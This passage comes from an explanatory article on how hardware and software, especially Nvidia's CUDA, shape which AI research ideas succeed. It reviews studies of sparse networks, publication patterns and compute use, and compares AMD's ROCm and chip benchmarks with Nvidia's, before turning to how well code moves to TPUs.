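Better kernels alone would not make training efficient, however. For each weight matrix, training takes three multiplications of about equal size: one to compute the outputs, one to pass the error back, and one to work out how each weight should change. The first two involve the sparse weights. The third multiplies two dense matrices, because the training method uses the changes computed for the zeros to select which weights to keep. Even if the first two took no time, all three together would still take a third as long as before. The method also stores running averages for every weight, including the zeros, and starts from a dense network that it thins out gradually. Gao and colleagues think researchers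 can solve these problems with considerable work.

They also argue that no chip could make such networks as efficient as dense ones. A chip that loads weights in blocks wastes memory bandwidth on zeros. To avoid this, it would have to send each weight separately to the right arithmetic unit, which requires wiring that can carry any weight to any unit. That wiring takes up space that a chip designed for dense networks uses for more arithmetic units. Google's TPUs also depend on dense blocks, so they would have the same problem as Nvidia's GPUs.

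This argument is convincing about the speed of each operation, but sparse networks need fewer operations. If a sparse chip had only a tenth as many arithmetic units as a dense one but could keep them supplied with data, it would still process a matrix with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000 about 100 times faster. Gao and colleagues don't estimate the size of the wiring penalty, so a chip designed for sparsity might close much of the gap but not all of it. Nvidia's choices explain some of the disadvantage of sparse networks, and the rest comes from the training method and the physical layout of any chip.

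### Cheaper routes to readable networks

A year later, weight-sparse training still needed substantially more computation than ordinary training, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, including Hooker. The survey adds that it remains hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. One partial remedy is to make only some of the network sparse. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a model with a sparse core and a dense output layer gives up less capability than a fully sparse one.

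A more promising approach starts with a trained dense model instead of training a sparse one from scratch. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace each weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones. The numbers passed between the two become the units that researchers study. They replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small, then briefly retrained the nonzero values. The resulting model predicted text as well as a weight-sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, and it used 21 million tokens instead of 2.9 billion. On two of four tasks, the circuits were of similar quality. On the other two, removing the circuits found in the model trained from scratch barely affected its performance, so they had probably missed the real mechanism. Removing the circuits found with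 the new method did reduce performance.

Because this method needs so little training, slow sparse kernels matter much less, and the model people use can stay dense. But both GPT-2 models in the comparison had only about 68% zeros, far below the 99.9% in OpenAI's sparsest models. Yan and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, but replaced only one of its matrices.

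## What the record of published papers shows

Capsule networks and sparse networks are well known partly because hardware held them back, so they can't show how often this happens to research ideas. Counting papers across a whole field avoids that selection problem, but it misses many abandoned ideas, because an idea that someone dropped after a slow first experiment usually leaves no paper.

### Who publishes at AI conferences

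AlexNet's success in 2012 surprised most computer scientists, and few had expected GPUs to matter so much. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) treat that surprise as a natural experiment, an event that affects one group but not another for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were about AI, and the other 47 covered subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing, which Ahmed and Wahed assumed deep learning had barely affected.

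They wanted to know how many papers each kind of institution would have published at the AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off. Their method, called generalized synthetic control, works as follows:

1. It finds the common trends in publication numbers at the non-AI conferences.
2. It uses the years before 2012 to estimate how closely each AI conference followed those trends.
3. It projects each AI conference forward from 2012, adjusting for the conference's size.
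4. It subtracts the projection from the actual number of papers.

| Institution | Papers per AI conference per year, relative to the projection |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 |

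The losses are measured against the projection, so the lower-ranked universities may still have published more papers than before. When Ahmed and Wahed divided the credit for each paper among its authors, universities ranked 51–200 also fell short of the projection.

Two checks support the result. Ahmed and Wahed applied the same method to software engineering conferences and found no jump in company papers after 2012. They also found no jump at AI conferences when they set the date of the shock to 2009. Something specific to AI after 2012 therefore probably changed who published.

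It is harder to show that access to computing power caused the companies' gain. Companies also had large private datasets and could outbid universities for researchers. Ahmed and Wahed rely partly on the wording of papers, which shows that large technology companies worked more on deep learning than universities did. That fits unequal access to chips, but companies may also have had more commercial use for deep learning. The timing supports their case somewhat. AlexNet needed only two GPUs, and the companies' gain was small until 2014. Using 10 to 100 GPUs at once became common between 2014 and 2016, and specialized chips such as TPUs allowed still more parallel training from 2016. The gain was much larger from then on and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. If hardware was the cause, the amount of it probably mattered at least as much as the type.

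This evidence is about who takes part in AI research. It doesn't show which ideas succeeded, because a university that lost its place at a conference to a company may have been working on the same ideas as that company.

### Computing power and citations

In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 13,921 papers from 2020 to 2025 at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, three leading conferences on language processing. They used a language model to find the GPUs each paper mentioned, after testing it on 400 hand-labeled papers. They multiplied the number of GPUs by the peak 16-bit speed of each GPU's tensor cores. Eight A100s, for example, count as 8 × 312, or 2,496 trillion operations per second.

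The median computing capacity reported in papers rose from about 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equal to four Nvidia A100 chips. Papers on language-model agents and code-writing models reported the most capacity, and papers on syntax, sentiment and discourse structure generally reported less.

Hardware was spread much less evenly across papers than citations or awards were. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most hardware capacity had 84% to 90% of the total capacity, but only 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards. Of these papers, 14.5% were among the most-cited 10% for their conference and year, compared with 9.1% of the other papers.

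Large teams and people working on fashionable topics may have more GPUs and also get more citations, which could explain some of that gap. Chen and colleagues therefore adjusted for conference, year, topic, team size and the number of organizations involved. After these adjustments, papers with ten times the capacity ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations among papers on the same topic from the same year. Hardware explained an extra 0.4% of the variation in rankings. Adjusting also for the authors' earlier citations and experience, and for their institutions' standing, reduced the difference from 3.1 to 2.7 points among papers with complete data. With a different way of ranking citations, the difference was 1.3 points and could have been due to chance. Chen and colleagues describe these results as associations, not evidence of cause.

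Many papers also don't report their hardware. The share giving both the GPU model and the number of GPUs rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025, and the citation results rest on 2,194 papers from the first four years. Companies might not disclose large clusters, or academics might not mention a single GPU, and either habit would distort the comparison. Chen and colleagues found that, after accounting for year, conference and topic, company involvement and collaboration did almost nothing to predict which papers gave these details. This eases the concern about differences they could measure, but not about those they couldn't. A paper that uses a commercial model over the internet may also depend on thousands of chips without naming any. Even papers that give both details seldom include how long the GPUs ran.

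The results provide little evidence about the hardware lottery, for two reasons. Adjusting for topic makes the citation comparison fairer, but it also removes any effect that hardware has by drawing researchers from one topic to another. And every paper in the sample passed peer review, so the sample leaves out methods that ran too slowly for researchers to complete the experiments. Hardware could determine which ideas reach a conference and still have little influence on which accepted papers people cite.

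### Which chips the papers name

Both studies measure how much computing power researchers have, but Nvidia's hold on the field depends on whose chips they use. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracks the chips named in openly available AI papers. Its publisher belongs to a venture capital firm. The figures for 2026 are projections from papers that appeared by June 1:

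| Chip maker | Mentions in 2026 (projected) | Share of 49,339 mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 44,715 | 90.6% |
| Apple | 998 | 2.0% |
| AMD | 472 | 1.0% |
| Groq | 264 | 0.5% |
| Cerebras | 242 | 0.5% |
| Huawei (Ascend 910) | 213 | 0.4% |

Mentions of Google's TPUs fell by 7%, while mentions of AMD's chips nearly doubled. Nvidia's share has changed little, from a peak of 94% in 2023 to just under 90% in the first half of 2025, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Compute Index v4 (June 2025)*.

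The counts also show that new chips reach researchers slowly. The A100, released in 2020, is still by far the most mentioned chip, with 15,327 mentions. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, has 6,557. The B200 and its close relatives have 902. Few publishing researchers could therefore have used FlashAttention-4, an attention kernel written for the B200, when it came out.

Published papers are a poor guide to the largest AI companies, which keep much of their best work private. By October 2026, OpenAI had plans or contracts for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and nearly 19 gigawatts of other chips, according to the State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026). Anthropic had plans or contracts for up to about 1.3 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and up to 12 gigawatts of other chips. Most of these figures are upper limits on future capacity, but they suggest that the biggest buyers depend less on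 Nvidia than researchers who publish do.

Models that anyone can download are a middle case. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, searched the documentation of 3,876 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them. They found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 models and no sign of any chip for more than 40%. Nvidia therefore appears in at least two-thirds of the models that showed signs of any chip. That share may be slightly too high because they treated a mention of CUDA as strong evidence of Nvidia chips.

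These counts don't show why researchers use Nvidia. CUDA may lock them in, they may prefer the chips, or their university may own nothing else. The 2025 index came closer to linking hardware with ideas by sorting 6,356 papers by both chip and topic. Robotics was 19.6 percentage points more common among papers using Nvidia's Jetson, a small low-power computer, than among papers overall. But roboticists presumably chose the Jetson because it fits inside a robot, so the topic determined the chip. Language models were 42.5 points more common among papers using AMD's MI300, but that figure may be based on as few as three papers, the index's minimum for including a pairing of chip and topic.

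### Whether research has narrowed

If hardware rewards only a few kinds of computation, research might bunch together around them. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for this in the abstracts of AI papers posted on the preprint site arXiv up to August 2020. They used a program that groups words that tend to occur together, which gave them 557 usable topics. They then measured diversity in three ways. "Balance" captures how evenly papers are spread over topics. The Weitzman measure captures how different the topics are from one another, however few papers each has. The Rao-Stirling measure combines the two:

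diversity = Σ *p*ᵢ · *p*ⱼ · *d*ᵢⱼ

Here *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the shares of two topics, *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. With two topics at a distance of 1, an even split gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and a 90–10 split gives 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and leveled off from 2017. The Weitzman measure mostly rose and leveled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different selection of papers, a different topic program and equal numbers of papers from each year. They found broadly the same pattern, with a decline at the end in some versions.

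AI research covered a wider range of topics during the years when GPUs took over, which counts against the idea that GPUs immediately narrowed the field. But the hardware lottery is about methods, and separate topics can share a method. Finding tumors in scans and finding pedestrians in video, for example, can both rely on the same convolutional network. There are signs that methods narrowed while applications spread, since topics linked to symbolic AI and to statistical methods other than deep learning lost ground.

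Klinger and colleagues also found that papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than other papers, even in samples of equal size. Companies concentrated on subjects such as online advertising, recommendations and speeding up computation on GPUs, and did relatively little on health or ethics. Combined with Ahmed and Wahed's results, this suggests that hardware affects research ideas indirectly, because expensive computing gives companies a larger role and companies study fewer topics. This effect may not depend on companies alone, since MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were also among the narrowest institutions, though the estimates for single institutions are very uncertain. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive, and they discuss Hooker's argument without testing it.

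Later work did find narrowing across computer science as a whole. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of randomly paired papers from each year between 2015 and 2025. The average difference between computer science papers fell at a nearly steady rate, slowing slightly after 2021, while in mathematics and physics it hardly changed. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to computer scientists converging on deep learning and generative AI.

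The growth of AI could produce this result even if AI research had not narrowed. If AI papers grew from a fifth of computer science papers to half, the chance that two random papers are both about AI would rise from 4% to 25%. If AI papers resemble each other more than they resemble papers on other subjects, such as databases, the average difference between papers could fall without any change within either subject.

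*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares topics within AI, using papers on language, vision and machine learning. For each topic, it divides the number of papers in 2022–2024 by the number in 2019–2021. The number of papers on large language models grew 2.4-fold. The five topics that shrank most were classical inference, fairness theory, graph learning, the training of deep networks, and offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from recorded experience. How well a topic suits GPUs doesn't explain this list well. Graph learning often involves irregular connections that GPUs handle poorly, but fairness theory needs little hardware, and GPUs are very well suited to training deep networks.

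### What a better test would need

None of these studies isolates the effect of hardware on which ideas succeed. To do that, a study would have to judge how well each idea suits the hardware from its mathematics, for example by the share of its work that is matrix multiplication and the number of steps that must run in order. Measured speed would be misleading because popular ideas already have better kernels.

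A test of the hardware lottery would also need a change that helped some ideas and not others, for reasons unrelated to their promise. The 2024 release of PyTorch's FlexAttention may be one. It made many variants of attention fast at once but did not help recurrent networks or the attention variants it didn't support. Researchers could compare how often people used supported and unsupported variants before and after the release. PyTorch's developers had popular variants such as ALiBi in mind, so the fairest comparison would use obscure ones that FlexAttention happened to support. If those spread and similar unsupported ones did not, missing software would be the likely reason.

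That experiment would test software support but not the chips. To test the chips, a public funder with more applicants than machines could randomly assign qualified researchers time on Nvidia GPUs, TPUs or other accelerators, then track what each group worked on. An idea that did badly on every chip would probably be weak or poorly suited to hardware built for matrix multiplication. If an idea did well on TPUs but badly on GPUs, Nvidia's chips or software would be the likely cause.

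In either design, researchers would have to record abandoned ideas, perhaps from code repositories or experiment logs, since most of them don't appear in published papers. They would also need to judge quality separately from speed, for example by comparing methods after the same number of training examples, however long each one took. Even then, they could only compare ideas on existing chips.

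## CUDA's rise and AMD's attempt to match it

Nvidia's chips account for about nine in ten chip mentions in AI papers, but that share doesn't show whether researchers prefer those chips or find it too hard to switch. The best test is a comparison with AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs. AMD's GPUs also run threads in lockstep groups and have special units for multiplying matrices, so an idea that suits one company's chips usually suits the other's. If an idea runs well on Nvidia's chips but badly on AMD's, the most likely cause is software.

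### From Brook to 11 million developers

CUDA grew out of a research project at Stanford. In the early 2000s, scientists who wanted to calculate on a GPU had to express their calculations as graphics operations. To get around this, Buck, Foley and colleagues (2004), in *Brook for GPUs*, extended the programming language C with a few constructs for applying one operation to many pieces of data. Their compiler hid most of the graphics hardware from the programmer.

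Ian Buck, who led Brook's development, joined Nvidia in 2004. The company announced CUDA in November 2006 and released it in 2007. As with Brook, Buck changed C as little as possible. In Computer Weekly's *CUDA at 20* (2026), he says that inventing a whole new language "would have been the academic thing". Nvidia also kept old programs working, and by Buck's account code for CUDA 1.0 still runs on the company's latest chips.

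Nvidia put CUDA into all its GPUs, including gaming cards whose buyers mostly had no use for it. Wccftech reports that this raised the company's costs and shrank its margins. Buck says that CUDA cost Nvidia billions and made no money for ten years. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Fortune (2024) that "for 10, 15 years, the markets that fuel Nvidia today just didn't exist". But researchers could now use an ordinary graphics card as a programmable parallel computer. The Stanford group that trained deep belief networks in 2009 and Cireşan's group a year later both used a gaming card, the GTX 280.

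After AlexNet's success, Nvidia began writing software specifically for neural networks. In 2014 it released cuDNN, a library of tuned kernels for convolutions and other common operations. Until then, framework developers had written many of these kernels themselves, as Krizhevsky did for AlexNet. Now they could call Nvidia's kernels instead, and Nvidia updated them for each new chip. The library made standard networks faster but did little for designs such as capsules, whose operations it didn't cover.

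*CUDA turns 20, with 11 million developers* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Nvidia counted more than 11 million CUDA developers and over 1,000 libraries by November 2026. The developer count is the company's own and doesn't show how many developers use CUDA regularly.

### What keeps users on CUDA

Existing code is the most obvious obstacle. A compiled CUDA program can't run on an AMD or Intel GPU, because the chips use different instructions. Yang, Zheng and colleagues point out in *HETGPU* (2025) that even someone with the source code must recompile it and often fix it by hand. But many researchers never write a kernel, and PyTorch also runs on AMD's chips. The obstacle is greatest for people who write their own CUDA kernels or depend on someone else's, as people with unusual ideas often do. Mamba's original kernel, for instance, uses one of Nvidia's libraries.

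A program that calls Nvidia's libraries also benefits from tuning its owner could not afford. Buck told Computer Weekly that 400 Nvidia engineers spent four months making DeepSeek-R1, a language model from China, run faster on one Nvidia system. They made 38 major changes, switched to 4-bit numbers and quadrupled the model's speed on the same GPUs. Programming interfaces that work on every maker's chips give up some of this tuning. Abraham and Okoli report that programs using these interfaces often reach only 50% to 80% of the speed of code written for one chip.

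Large models run on many chips at once, and the chips have to keep exchanging partial results. Nvidia's library for this, NCCL, works closely with the company's own networking equipment, so a rival has to match the network as well as the chip.

The CUDA toolkit also includes debuggers and profilers, which help programmers find out why a kernel returns wrong numbers or where it runs slowly. Someone who moves to another chip has to learn new tools at the stage when the most things go wrong. People who know CUDA are also easier to hire, which Peddie counts among the platform's benefits. But he warns that any team that writes code directly in CUDA will find it harder to switch platforms.

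CUDA's license adds a legal obstacle. Under Nvidia's *EULA* (2026), developers may use the toolkit to write applications "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs". They may not reverse engineer or decompile what its tools produce "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". Tom's Hardware found the second restriction in the license that comes with CUDA 11.6 and later, but not in the documentation for 11.4 and 11.5. Because this restriction applies to the output of Nvidia's tools, read literally it doesn't stop a company from converting source code it wrote itself.

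These obstacles grow as more people use CUDA. If a student publishes a new method with a CUDA kernel, anyone with a recent Nvidia GPU can try it the same day, while the owner of an AMD GPU may have to convert the kernel first. That gives the next student a reason to choose Nvidia, library developers a reason to test on Nvidia's chips first, and employers a reason to ask for CUDA experience. This can continue even if nobody thinks Nvidia's chips are better. Huang calls it the "CUDA flywheel" and describes hundreds of millions of GPUs attracting developers, whose breakthroughs open new markets and sell more GPUs.

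### When leaving pays

A user who wants to save money should leave when

saving per unit of work × amount of work > one-off cost of moving

The saving has to allow for any loss of speed. If the rival's chips cost a fraction *p* of the current price per hour and run at a fraction *s* of the current speed, the same work costs *p* ÷ *s* as much as before. The condition becomes

(1 − *p* ÷ *s*) × current spending > one-off cost of moving

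As an illustration with invented numbers, take a rival at 70% of the price and 90% of the speed. The work now costs 0.70 ÷ 0.90, or 78%, of what it did, which saves 22%. If moving costs $5 million, it pays only for a user who would otherwise spend more than about $22.5 million. Small changes in speed have a large effect on this threshold:

| Rival's speed (illustrative, at 70% of the price) | Saving | Spending above which a $5 million move pays |
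|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | $16.7 million |
| 90% | 22% | $22.5 million |
| 80% | 12.5% | $40 million |
| 75% | 6.7% | $75 million |
| 70% | none | never |

Poor software raises the amount a user must spend on chips before switching to a rival pays off, because it slows the rival's chips and makes switching more expensive. Only spending before the user would have to rewrite the code anyway counts toward that amount. For the fastest kernels, that period can be a single generation of chips.

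The condition also separates lock-in from merit. If the rival's chips run at 90% of the speed of Nvidia's, a user who spends $10 million stays with Nvidia because of lock-in, even though the rival would do the work for less. At 65% of the speed, the same user stays because Nvidia's chips do the work more cheaply.

Most universities spend too little on computing for the savings from switching hardware to cover the cost of the move. A research group that spends $500,000 on computing would save about $111,000 in the illustrative case, which might not pay for one engineer for a year. Researchers also often use a shared cluster for free, so they would do the work of moving while the university kept the savings. In *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues, 2026), 50 researchers who simulate atoms and molecules write that research groups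 with limited resources struggle to move to new hardware, and that their field has little leverage over chip makers.

One proposal is to share the cost. If the field agreed on a short list of operations it needs, chip makers could supply tuned versions behind a common interface, and researchers could switch between them. In the illustrative case, a hundred groups that spend $500,000 each would together save about $11 million, more than twice the $5 million cost of a move. But a shared list helps only the methods that use its operations, so a group with an unusual idea would still need its own kernels.

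The cost of switching chips hardly matters to the largest AI companies, because a 22% saving on $10 billion of spending is $2.2 billion, enough to pay for hundreds of switches. This fits the State of AI Report's figures, which show that Anthropic and OpenAI have arranged for far more capacity on other chips than on Nvidia's. Lock-in should therefore be strongest among small users, who include most people who publish research.

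### AMD's translators

ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, is a largely open-source collection of compilers, libraries and tools. Programmers write its kernels in HIP, which AMD kept so close to CUDA that many commands differ only in their first letters. For example, CUDA's `cudaMalloc`, which reserves memory on the GPU, becomes `hipMalloc`. A tool called HIPIFY makes most of these replacements automatically, and the same HIP code can be compiled for AMD or Nvidia chips.

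CUDA code may need more than renamed functions to work well on AMD chips. Nvidia's chips run threads in lockstep groups of 32, while AMD's use groups of 32 or 64, depending on the chip. A kernel that assumes groups of 32 can return wrong results on a chip that uses groups of 64. Even when the results are right, a tile size that suits one chip's internal memory may be slow on another.

ZLUDA, an open-source project, works on CUDA programs that are already compiled. While a program runs, ZLUDA replaces Nvidia's software and translates the instructions for another maker's GPU. Users therefore don't need the source code, but Nvidia's license now restricts this kind of translation. Yang and colleagues built a prototype called hetGPU, which compiles a program once into a neutral form, then translates that form for an Nvidia, AMD, Intel or Tenstorrent chip when the program starts. Developers have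 to compile their programs with hetGPU first, so it doesn't work on existing compiled CUDA programs.

A translator can make a program run, but the program also has to run fast.

### Rated and achieved speed

In 2024 AMD's MI300X looked better than Nvidia's H100 on paper. It had a higher rated speed, more memory and a lower cost. Analysts at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, spent five months testing whether users could get that performance. In *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024), they timed matrix multiplications of the sizes that Meta used to train a Llama model with 70 billion weights:

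| 16-bit matrix multiplication | H100 | MI300X |
|---|---|---|
| Rated speed (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 1,307 |
| Achieved speed | about 720 | about 620 |
| Share of rated speed achieved | 73% | 47% |

AMD's chip was rated 32% faster than Nvidia's but ran 14% slower in use. The gap was wider with 8-bit numbers, where AMD's chip reached about 990 trillion operations per second and Nvidia's about 1,280 trillion. AMD's results came from a special version of its software that a senior AMD engineer had put together by hand and that took about five hours to build. The version AMD released to the public was even slower.

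For months, a bug slowed matrix multiplication for most researchers using PyTorch on AMD's MI300X. PyTorch has two common commands for multiplying matrices, and they should run equally fast. AMD had two libraries for the job, and the command that most people use called the one that was not well tuned for the MI300X. AMD fixed the bug after Patel and colleagues reported it. They found no bugs in Nvidia's software during the same tests.

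Software explains only part of the difference between 47% and 100%. SemiAnalysis notes that rated speeds are based on a chip's top clock speed, which neither company's chips can hold in real work. But the MI300X beat Nvidia's chips in the test of memory speed, and experimental versions of AMD's software ran faster than the public one on the same hardware. Patel and colleagues concluded that AMD's software was holding the chip back. With the public software, the MI300X did less training work per dollar than the H100 despite its lower cost, so companies training models on Nvidia's chips had good reason to stay even if switching was free.

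They also reported that the parts of PyTorch that Meta didn't use had many bugs on AMD's chips, and that AMD's customers got good speeds mainly from hand-written kernels for a few well-defined jobs. A second chip maker naturally supports the most popular operations first, so a researcher with an unusual method may be even worse off on its chips than on Nvidia's.

AMD's position had begun to improve by mid-2025. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2025) of chips serving language models to many users at once, Nvidia's H100 and H200 typically answered faster under light loads, but AMD's MI300X handled more total work under heavy ones.

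A later AMD chip, the MI355X, has ratings comparable to Nvidia's B200, and in 2026 it came much closer to matching that chip in practice. Peddie reports that in June the MI355X finished within about 5% to 6% of the B200 on two language-model tasks in MLPerf Training, a benchmark to which companies submit their own tuned results. In May, SemiAnalysis found that serving GLM-5, a large Chinese model, on a single server using 8-bit numbers was about 40% cheaper with the MI355X than with the B200.

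AMD still had trouble with more complicated setups. Companies that serve large models combine techniques such as using 4-bit numbers, reading prompts and writing answers on separate chips, and spreading a mixture-of-experts model over dozens of chips. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, compared these setups on AMD's and Nvidia's chips. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026), a summary of their results, describes AMD's main weakness as "composability", meaning that each technique worked well alone but they worked badly together. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, from August, the MI355X fell behind at high throughput despite having 1.5 times the memory of the B200. SemiAnalysis attributed this to kernels that AMD had not yet optimized.

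Some of Nvidia's remaining lead comes from hardware. A standard server links eight GPUs directly and uses a slower network to reach GPUs in other servers, but Nvidia also sells a rack in which all 72 GPUs share fast links. On one large model, this rack gave about three times as much output per GPU. Improving ROCm would not give the MI355X such links. AMD's answer is Helios, a 72-GPU rack that uses its next chip, the MI455X.

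AMD's rental prices are now low enough to make moving from Nvidia attractive. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026), a partnership project and not an independent test, gives average on-demand rental prices of $4.71 for the MI355X and $7.80 for the B200. If those prices are right, AMD's chip costs 60% as much to rent. At roughly 95% of the B200's speed, as in the MLPerf tests, a user would save about 36%, so a $5 million move would pay for itself if the user would otherwise spend more than about $14 million on B200s. A user whose code reached only 60% of the B200's speed would save nothing.

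SemiAnalysis's analysts once gave AMD no chance of catching up with Nvidia, but in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat*, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) give it "a great chance of success" if it can make its Helios racks reliably and give its own programmers enough GPUs. Those programmers have less than a tenth of the stable GPU capacity that Nvidia's have. In July, AMD took machines away from a team that was close to matching Nvidia's automated tests for vLLM, a popular program for serving models, and the team fell further behind.

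The MI455X is rated at 20 petaflops for 8-bit arithmetic, against 17.5 for Nvidia's Rubin. But it uses a completely different instruction set from the MI355X, so AMD has to write and test kernels for both AMD chips, which will also strain its programmers.

### Thin layers over CUDA code

Chip makers can avoid much of this work by reusing code written for Nvidia chips. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) studied how this happened in llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on one's own computer. Its founder first wrote it for CPUs so that people could run Meta's Llama models without an expensive GPU. By March 2026 it supported 17 kinds of hardware. Lee and colleagues examined the 7,681 sets of changes the project had accepted by then and identified who employed the contributors.

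About 800 of these changes were to the CUDA code, nearly twice as many as for Apple's chips, which came second. Nvidia's own engineers made only a minority of the CUDA changes. Most came from the project's core team and outside volunteers, and the most active contributor was a researcher at a German university. People improve Nvidia's platform without pay because so many users have its chips.

AMD and Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU maker, took advantage of the same work. They mostly added a thin layer to the CUDA code that replaces each CUDA command with their own equivalent when a user compiles the program. This takes little effort, and fixes and improvements to the CUDA code usually benefit owners of AMD and Moore Threads chips too. So for llama.cpp's users, CUDA code is less of a barrier than the license and the incompatible chips suggest.

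The drawback is that both companies depend on designs that suit Nvidia's chips. Patel and colleagues had made a similar complaint in 2024, arguing that many of AMD's libraries performed poorly and had compatibility problems because they were modified copies of Nvidia's. Researchers who want to reach every llama.cpp user also still have good reason to write in CUDA first, so the thin layers reinforce CUDA as the standard even as they make AMD's chips more useful.

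Nvidia's share of the changes to llama.cpp's code for Vulkan, an open standard that works on many makers' GPUs, rose from almost nothing to about half by 2026. One Nvidia change added a feature that works only on its own chips, and another contributor promptly asked for a version that others could use. Lee and colleagues see this as an attempt to steer the open alternative toward Nvidia's hardware. It could also be ordinary work to make Nvidia's chips run well, and the number of changes doesn't show which explanation is right. The study covers one program that people run mostly on their own machines, so it provides little evidence about training on large clusters.

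### Anthropic's move to AMD

In July 2026 AMD announced that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would use up to 2 gigawatts of its MI450-series chips, with the first gigawatt starting in the first half of 2027. Anthropic already used the MI355X. The two companies also plan to use Claude to speed up work on ROCm and to tune Anthropic's programs for AMD's chips. According to Shan and colleagues, Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of computing, had Claude get the company's software for serving Claude running on AMD hardware over a weekend.

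This suggests that a leading laboratory can now make the move quickly, at least for serving models. But software that runs on a new chip still needs more work to run cheaply, and Brown's account doesn't include speeds. Anthropic is also an unusually easy case, because it already runs its models on several companies' chips and so doesn't depend on CUDA alone.

AMD is also paying to attract customers. It has committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and it has given OpenAI and Meta rights to AMD stock. Shan and colleagues estimate that if OpenAI and Meta buy enough chips and AMD's share price reaches $600, the stock could be worth about 105% of what they pay for the chips. This could lower the effective price to almost nothing for the buyers who already had the most to gain from switching. University researchers get no such offer. They may still benefit if the large customers' engineers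 fix bugs in ROCm, though those fixes will mostly concern the operations that large customers use.

### Nvidia's case, and CUDA's age

Nvidia's managers say that customers stay because the whole system works better. Buck points out that thousands of software engineers report to the same team that designs the chips and keep improving customers' kernels after the sale. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $50–60 billion and argues that nobody would risk that much without confidence that it will work. He adds that suppliers who don't talk to each other each build in extra safety margin, which wastes power and money.

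The benchmarks support this argument. Nvidia's software worked without special help in 2024, and even perfect translation of CUDA code would not remove the advantage of Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. AMD has to buy the switch chips for its Helios rack from Broadcom and add hundreds of other chips to boost weak signals inside the rack.

But performance and lock-in are hard to separate over time. Nvidia can afford 400 engineers for one model because it sells so many chips, and its software improves partly because millions of people use it and report problems. A buyer who picks Nvidia today purely for speed benefits from earlier buyers who may have had no practical alternative. The advantage to the buyer is still real, but because of this history, a rival with an equally good chip would start out behind.

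Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler project LLVM, argues that CUDA's age has also become a burden. In *Democratizing AI Compute*, a 2025 series of essays for Modular, the company he co-founded, he writes that Nvidia designed CUDA long before modern AI and has added to it ever since, so developers now have to cope with many layers of software and incompatible versions. Lattner has a commercial interest in this argument because Modular sells an alternative. The company's language, Mojo, resembles Python and lets programmers write kernels for both Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs.

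The rewriting of FlashAttention for the B200 shows that Nvidia's promise to keep old code running doesn't extend to the fastest code. A team that must rewrite its most important kernels for Nvidia's next chip anyway has less to lose by writing them for AMD's, or in a language that covers both. Mojo can reduce how much code such a team maintains, but someone still has to tune the kernels for each new chip, and Nvidia has far more people to do that than Modular.

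## Moving research code to Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium

AMD's GPUs resemble Nvidia's closely enough that a tool can convert much CUDA code by renaming commands. That doesn't work for Google's TPUs or for Trainium, the accelerator Amazon designed and rents out through its cloud service. Their designs differ too much from Nvidia's, so anyone who depends on a CUDA kernel has to write a new one. Everyone else relies on a framework to produce instructions for their chip. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all officially support several kinds of chip, so in principle the same Python code should run on any of those chips.

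### Testing 191 functions on two chips

*The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh, Hooker and colleagues, 2023) tested how well machine learning code moves between types of chip. It tested single functions, such as sorting a list or applying one layer, instead of whole models. Testing whole models would have favored popular designs, because engineers have already tuned the operations they use. One broken function would also have hidden any problems in the steps after it.

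They chose the functions as follows:

1. They listed every function in each framework: 2,898 in PyTorch, 2,718 in TensorFlow and 1,091 in JAX.
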